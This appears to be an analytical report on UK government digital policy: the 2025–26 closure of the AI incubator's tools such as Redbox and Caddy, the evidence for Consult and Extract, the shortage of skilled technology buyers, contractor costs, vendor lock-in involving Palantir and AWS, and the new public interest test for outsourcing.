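Gilbert concluded that a central team does best with stand-alone services, which need little from departments except permission to use their data. She gave Caddy as an example, and was confident that GDS could deliver the GOV.UK app and digital wallet for the same reason. "Transforming Departments is harder," she said. We have only her account, and the department's team may have had good reasons, such as the cost of maintaining software someone else had written. Stand-alone tools avoid that sort of veto, but no department has a stake in keeping them going.

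### The closures

The incubator announced in October 2025 that it was winding Redbox down and retired the code that December. Microsoft's Copilot and Google's Gemini had become widely available in government. Copilot came with packages government had already bought, according to Neowin's *UK government says AI has been successful so far*. The Redbox team moved to other tools, including GOV.UK Chat, a chatbot that answers the public's questions about government services.

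Ian Murray, the minister for digital government, described further closures in a letter of 1 April 2026, which the Science, Innovation and Technology Committee published as *Correspondence from Minister for Digital Government and Data* (2026). Besides Redbox, he listed Caddy, Medguard and Parlex, a research assistant for parliamentary debates, questions and committee hearings. Murray wrote that "more modern, widely available platforms" had superseded several of them, as Global Government Forum's *UK closes AI pilots amid ‘strategic changes’ to prioritise legacy tech overhaul* (2026) reported in May. The engineers would move to areas such as social housing and education. In the same letter, Murray announced a pause to a strategy on when government should build technology and when to buy it.

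The incubator's website does not entirely match the letter. This is the latest information on each tool, most of it from between June and September 2026:

| Tool | Purpose | Latest status |
|---|---|---|
| Redbox | General assistant for officials | Retired |
| Parlex | Searching parliamentary records | Closed, according to the minister; still on the website in July, with over 700 active users |
| Caddy | Drafting answers for Citizens Advice advisers | Closed, according to the minister; "live" on the website in September, in over 40 offices |
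| Medguard | Checking prescriptions | Ended as published research |
| Consult | Sorting responses to public consultations | In testing, and starting to expand across the civil service |
| Extract | Turning old planning documents into digital records | Available to every local planning authority in England |
| DBT Assist | The trade department's successor to Redbox | In use |

Caddy is the most puzzling case. Its entry on the September page may have been out of date, although someone had edited the page after the change of prime minister in July. Or the incubator may have stopped its own work on Caddy while Citizens Advice kept using it. According to the website, more than 70 further offices were waiting for it.

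Murray's explanation fits some of these tools better than others. Commercial assistants clearly replaced Redbox. They could partly replace Parlex too, especially since the incubator has published a connector that lets them search the parliamentary record. But Medguard stopped because of poor data. Caddy, which the letter grouped with "internal pilots", was a tool for a charity's advisers, with a built-in step for a supervisor's approval.

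### Duplication or a head start?

The case that the incubator wasted its effort is strongest for Redbox, a thin layer over models owned by companies that were always likely to sell their own assistants. The trade department was already planning a trial of Copilot while it developed its version of Redbox. The incubator's user numbers nonetheless tripled between February 2025 and the announcement in October that Redbox would close.

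On the other hand, officials got a secure assistant before most departments had bought one, and a thin layer is fairly cheap to build and easy to abandon. Gilbert had complained that government keeps funding projects that don't work. In this case, it ended a working project because an alternative was good enough, and gave the engineers other things to build.

The code also stayed in use after the product ended. The trade department renamed its version DBT Assist. *From Redbox to DBT Assist* (Dennen and Chernbumroong, 2026) describes its move from general chat towards tools for particular tasks. One checks the argument and evidence in advice to ministers, and another gathers information about companies from internal databases. Apolitical, a network for public servants, published an updated version of this account after the department became the Department for Business, Innovation, Science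 and Trade. Both accounts rely on a policy adviser's praise and give no measurements, so it isn't clear how much better DBT Assist is than Copilot for these tasks.

The incubator has better evidence for Consult, which suggests the main themes in consultation responses and sorts the responses into them. For a review of the water industry, it sorted more than 50,000 responses in about two hours for £240, and experts took 22 hours to check the results. Government publicised that Consult agreed with at least one of two expert groups 83% of the time, while the groups agreed with each other only 55% of the time. That comparison favours Consult, because matching either of two groups is easier than matching a particular one. The incubator's evaluation list, *Insights*, gives a fairer figure, which is that reviewers left Consult's themes unchanged for 64% to 69% of responses. This is still above the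 55% agreement between the expert groups, but reviewers who start from a suggestion are more likely to agree with it.

The incubator says that testing Consult on 26 live consultations saved over half a million pounds. That is about a tenth of what the whole team spent in 2024–25, so Consult would have to be used much more widely for its savings alone to cover the incubator's costs. It could save that much, since the government estimates that analysing consultations by hand costs about £20 million a year.

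The incubator tested Extract with more than 30 planning authorities and found that it could cut the time they spend creating digital records by about half. It often produced a good draft, but staff still had to check and correct it.

The incubator now leaves more of the general-purpose work to industry. Its tool Lex, for instance, lets commercial assistants such as Copilot search 1.5 million sections of legislation. This approach would have avoided most of the duplication in Redbox, but it wasn't possible in 2023 because officials had no approved assistant to connect such a tool to. It would not have helped Caddy, whose main problem may have been funding. In March 2025 the charity was planning a national rollout but still didn't know who would pay for it.

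## Buying technology from suppliers and consultants

Gilbert thinks government overpays for technology because the officials who buy it can't tell what it should cost. Two committees of MPs have found a similar shortage of skill. Nobody has measured how much this shortage costs taxpayers, partly because government doesn't know how much it spends on technology.

### Why Gilbert thinks government overpays

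Gilbert told Computing in 2025 that suppliers take advantage of officials who don't deeply understand what they are buying. An official who doesn't know how long a system takes to build can't tell a fair quote from one that is several times too high. The supplier may also pass work on to other companies, each of which takes a share of the money.

Gilbert said suppliers "don't necessarily have the best interests of government in mind", and that she had seen this repeatedly with big technology companies. The criticism did not obviously serve her hosts or her funders. She was speaking at an event held by ServiceNow, which sells software to governments, and both her employers have taken money from the founder of Oracle, which also sells software to governments.

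Gilbert would have engineers on hand when officials draw up contracts, and would cap the price. She said suppliers should deliver the system in stages and work alongside its users, instead of going away for four years and coming back with something out of date.

The price limit and the staged delivery both depend on having in-house engineers. If officials guess the limit, they may set it too high to save money, or so low that good companies don't bid. Staged delivery lets a department stop before it has spent the whole budget, but only if someone there can tell whether the first stage works.

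Gilbert did not give Computing an example with prices. Two cases involving her old teams fit the pattern of government overpaying: a company sold the free Redbox code back to government, and one 10DS engineer replaced legal analysis that the Cabinet Office had been about to buy for £1.5 million. But people retell stories like these because they are striking, so the stories are a poor guide to how much government usually overpays.

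### Stopping what fails

Gilbert recalled that roughly £250 million went into data infrastructure programmes, much of it for little value, but this is hard to check. When she told the Science, Innovation and Technology Committee that government was also still funding failed projects, the chair suggested that she write in and name them.

The usual estimate is that the public sector spends at least £56 billion with technology suppliers over four years, so even if all £250 million was wasted, that is less than half of 1% of the spending. Gilbert was describing only the programmes she had seen, so total waste could be far larger, but her figure can't show that it is.

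Gilbert's proposal to run government like a hedge fund would start with the spending review, in which the Treasury sets departments' budgets. She wants to digitise it so that software scans each request for money and sends it back before an official reads it if it has no plan for evaluating the results. She also saw departments ask separately for much the same thing when buying it together would have been much cheaper. Nobody noticed, because a different Treasury team deals with each department.

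Joe Hill, then policy director of the think tank Reform and a former Treasury official, told the same MPs that bad projects are hard to refuse because departments often put a new project into the same business case as the running costs of an existing service. The Treasury can't reject the project without cutting off the service, so it approves both. Richard Pope said that many of the original GDS's savings came from reviewing planned digital projects and approving or rejecting them, and that the new digital centre needs that power. Engineers could advise on which projects to stop, but someone would need the authority to act on their advice.

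A hedge fund also soon finds out when an investment is losing money, an advantage government lacks. Reoffending data took two years to arrive for the probation contracts that Gilbert criticised in her essay on policymaking, so anyone managing them as a portfolio would have waited that long to learn which were failing. Managing contracts as a portfolio suits software better, because a department can see within weeks whether staff use a new tool. But it still can't switch off a bad benefits payment system until it has a replacement.

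### The shortage of skilled buyers

In June 2025, the Public Accounts Committee, which examines whether public spending is good value, supported much of Gilbert's diagnosis. According to Markson (2025), in *Government 'lacks capability' to address longstanding digital procurement issues*, the committee found that only 15 of government's 6,000 commercial staff worked full time on managing technology suppliers. The MPs called this "simply not tenable" and said major digital programmes had often failed because government struggled to be an "intelligent customer", meaning one that knows enough about a product to question the seller.

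Public bodies spend around £14 billion a year with those suppliers, or almost £1 billion for each of the 15 people. That ratio overstates the shortage. The National Audit Office's *Government's approach to technology suppliers* (2025) lists another 120 people with a digital focus at the Crown Commercial Service, a central buying agency. Departments also manage many of their own suppliers, and the £14 billion covers the whole public sector, including bodies that do their own buying.

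The £14 billion is an outside estimate. Computer Weekly's *Whitehall fails to recognise digital procurement challenge, says PAC* reported that government had "no central record of this spending". More than a year later, the government still couldn't publish annual figures for spending on digital transformation because its financial systems don't allow it, according to *Government unable to say how much it spends on digital transformation* (2026) from the Science and Technology Committee, which heard Gilbert's evidence under an earlier name. So the official evidence supports Gilbert on the lack of skill, but can't confirm that suppliers charge multiples of the real cost. That would require comparing what departments paid with what the work cost.

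The Public Accounts Committee wanted all 6,000 commercial staff to learn to work with digital specialists. By May 2026 more than 5,000 had completed at least one phase of digital training, according to Beyond the Vote's *Letter from the Permanent Secretary at the Cabinet Office* (2026), a summary of a progress report to the committee. Gilbert has little faith in mass training and criticised the videos that a consultancy made for an earlier scheme. But this training has a more modest purpose, since buyers can learn when to consult an engineer without becoming engineers themselves.

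Government may not have enough engineers to consult when it buys technology. A new Digital Commercial Centre of Excellence was to have just 24 experts, and the MPs feared that it would only advise while people without digital expertise continued to lead the buying. In June 2026 they wrote to the Cabinet Office and DSIT that they were "not yet reassured" about some of the recommendations the departments had marked as closed. According to Beyond the Vote's summary, *Letter to the Permanent Secretary at the Cabinet Office* (2026), one of their complaints was that government still had not said what proportion of its commercial staff were digital experts.

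### What contractors cost

Government also hires contractors by the day to fill technical posts it can't fill with its own staff. The Science, Innovation and Technology Committee reported in June 2026 that contractors cost about three times as much as civil servants. That figure probably comes from DSIT's January 2025 review of digital government.

This is probably the best financial argument for Gilbert's approach to pay. The incubator's average salary in 2024–25 was about 1.6 times the median in the civil service's digital profession. If the threefold figure holds for comparable jobs, a department could roughly halve what it spends on a role by replacing a contractor with someone on incubator pay. The saving would be smaller if contractors tend to be more senior than the staff in the comparison. A contractor is the better choice for a rare skill that a department needs for only three months.

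The committee's June report, *Rewiring the state*, quoted Gilbert's view that digital expertise in government is "far below industry", her complaint about directors general who move into technical posts from elsewhere, and her remarks on pay. The committee wanted every department to plan how it would rely less on contractors. It also called for a Government Chief Digital Officer at the rank of permanent secretary, the most senior in the civil service.

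### Vendor lock-in and Palantir

A department that can buy from only one company gains little from knowing the fair price. In March 2026 HM Revenue & Customs, the tax authority, signed a ten-year, £472 million contract with Amazon Web Services, the only bidder. Computer Weekly's *SIT Committee urges Palantir exit in push to end US cloud grip* reported that the committee treated this as a prime example of a market that isn't working.

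A supplier that a department can't easily leave can charge more than its rivals. Suppose a rival offers a service for £40 million a year, but moving to it would cost £60 million. Over a five-year contract, switching would cost £260 million in total, so the existing supplier can charge almost £52 million a year and still be cheaper. If engineers had designed the system so that moving cost only £10 million, that limit would be £42 million. Engineers can most easily keep the cost of moving down before the department signs the first contract, by insisting on open standards (published formats that any company's software can use) and a workable way to get the data out. This is a good reason to have engineers available when officials draw up contracts, as Gilbert suggests.

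The Science, Innovation and Technology Committee named lock-in as one of four barriers to digital government and said ministers seemed "worryingly comfortable" with it. It was most concerned about Palantir, an American data company. Palantir runs the NHS's Federated Data Platform, which connects information held in different parts of the health service. In its announcement of the report, *MPs warn that Palantir's increasing presence in the UK public sector* (2026), the committee said other companies could provide this kind of software.

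The MPs wanted government to use a break clause in February 2027 to leave the contract, and to publish a fully costed exit plan by the end of 2026. The NHS would then either build a replacement or find a British supplier. Building one would take many engineers, whom Gilbert says government is short of. A British supplier would address the committee's worry about dependence on the United States, but the NHS could find it just as hard to switch away from.

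The government's response, which the committee published on 22 October 2026, neither promised to use the break clause nor ruled it out. A health minister, Zubir Ahmed, has said the decision will come "later this year", according to Pulse's *Government will 'decide later this year' whether to end Palantir NHS contract*. The government agreed to write a strategy for ending lock-in, with more in-house capacity and wider use of open standards. It did not take up the proposal for a chief digital officer at the top rank, so it's unclear who would make departments follow the strategy.

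The government plans to use its size to get better terms. Its National Cloud Infrastructure Procurement could cover £10 billion to £40 billion of contracts over ten years, and officials expect it to give them more influence over suppliers. They have delayed its completion from December 2025 to April 2027. Buying together should lower prices, but a bad choice of supplier would affect many departments at once.

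### Joe Hill's alternative

Hill suggested a different solution to the same problems when he spoke to the Science, Innovation and Technology Committee. He thinks government should buy more software as a service, which is ready-made software that the supplier runs and updates for a regular fee. He said departments tend to pay a company to build custom software as if they would never have to replace it. Hill, who used to approve such projects, called this assumption "kind of a myth". Most other organisations now subscribe to whole applications, or more often to components that their own experts put together.

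A subscription lets a department try the software before committing, and drop it if it doesn't work. The supplier can also spread the cost of improvements across all its customers. But the department keeps paying and may come to depend on the product, as the public sector already depends on Microsoft's. Hill's plan therefore requires rival suppliers that departments can switch to, and he told the MPs that many government technology contracts attract one bidder or none. He thinks government pays too much attention to the very largest and smallest companies, and that promising medium-sized ones can't get onto the bigger contracts because they can't show they are large enough.

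Hill still agrees with Gilbert on several points. He wants government to keep building up its in-house skills, because good suppliers are frustrated when nobody there can answer their questions. He would hire more people from industry on tours of duty and end projects that aren't working. He also criticised "pilotitis", in which a department announces a small trial that then disappears whether or not it was any good.

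Gilbert and Hill explain delays differently. Gilbert complained about suppliers who disappear for four years. Hill said that a department can spend a year writing the business case, another getting approvals and a third choosing a supplier, by which time the technology has moved on. Hill also thinks that the elaborate checks make projects so slow and expensive that they go wrong, which then seems to justify the checks. Involving engineers in contract negotiations would help with this only if their review could replace some of the existing approvals, because adding another required sign-off would make the problem worse.

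Gilbert and Hill disagree mainly over what the in-house engineers should spend their time on. Gilbert wants government to build far more of its own technology, whereas Hill wants it mostly to choose products and connect them. Redbox is evidence for Hill's view, since commercial assistants overtook it within about two years. Consult and Extract are better examples for Gilbert, because few customers outside government need to sort consultation responses or digitise old planning records. It seems sensible to buy what every large organisation uses and build what only government needs, and both approaches require people who can tell which technology belongs in each category.

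Subscriptions and salaries usually come out of day-to-day budgets, while a department can often pay for a specially built system as a capital investment. The Science, Innovation and Technology Committee said that between 43% and 46% of digital spending comes from day-to-day budgets, and wanted this to reach 75% by the end of the current spending review period. Until that share rises, departments may keep commissioning large one-off systems because they can get money for them.

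### The public interest test and the missing strategy

In June 2026 the government introduced a rule that should make departments consider doing more work themselves. The procurement policy note *PPN 024* (2026) requires central government bodies to carry out a "public interest test" before starting any project that could lead to a services contract worth more than £1 million. They must examine whether they could provide the service in-house, taking account of wider benefits as well as cost, but they remain free to outsource it. Bodies that spend at least £100 million a year on contracts must also publish a five-year insourcing strategy.

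The test begins on 1 April 2027, after the Palantir break clause. It has no general exemption for technology, so it should apply to most large contracts for building or running government systems. But it exempts some research and technical data work, as well as projects that have already passed an early approval stage. Once a department has tested a service and set up a framework (a standing agreement with approved suppliers), it can place later orders for that service without another test.

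Most contracts that a department awards directly, without competition, are exempt from the test, but those it awards because only one supplier is technically able to do the work are not. So a department that says it has no alternative to its current supplier will at least have to consider doing the work itself. To consider that seriously, it needs someone who can estimate what an in-house system would cost to build and maintain. Without engineers, the test could easily become a form that officials fill in before outsourcing as usual.

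Departments also still lack general guidance on when to build technology and when to buy it. David Knott, the government's chief technology officer, told MPs in March 2025 that a Digital Sourcing Strategy would provide this, and that work on it would take place that summer. Ian Murray paused the strategy in April 2026. The government does not seem to have announced that work has resumed, though the promised strategy on lock-in may cover some of the same questions.
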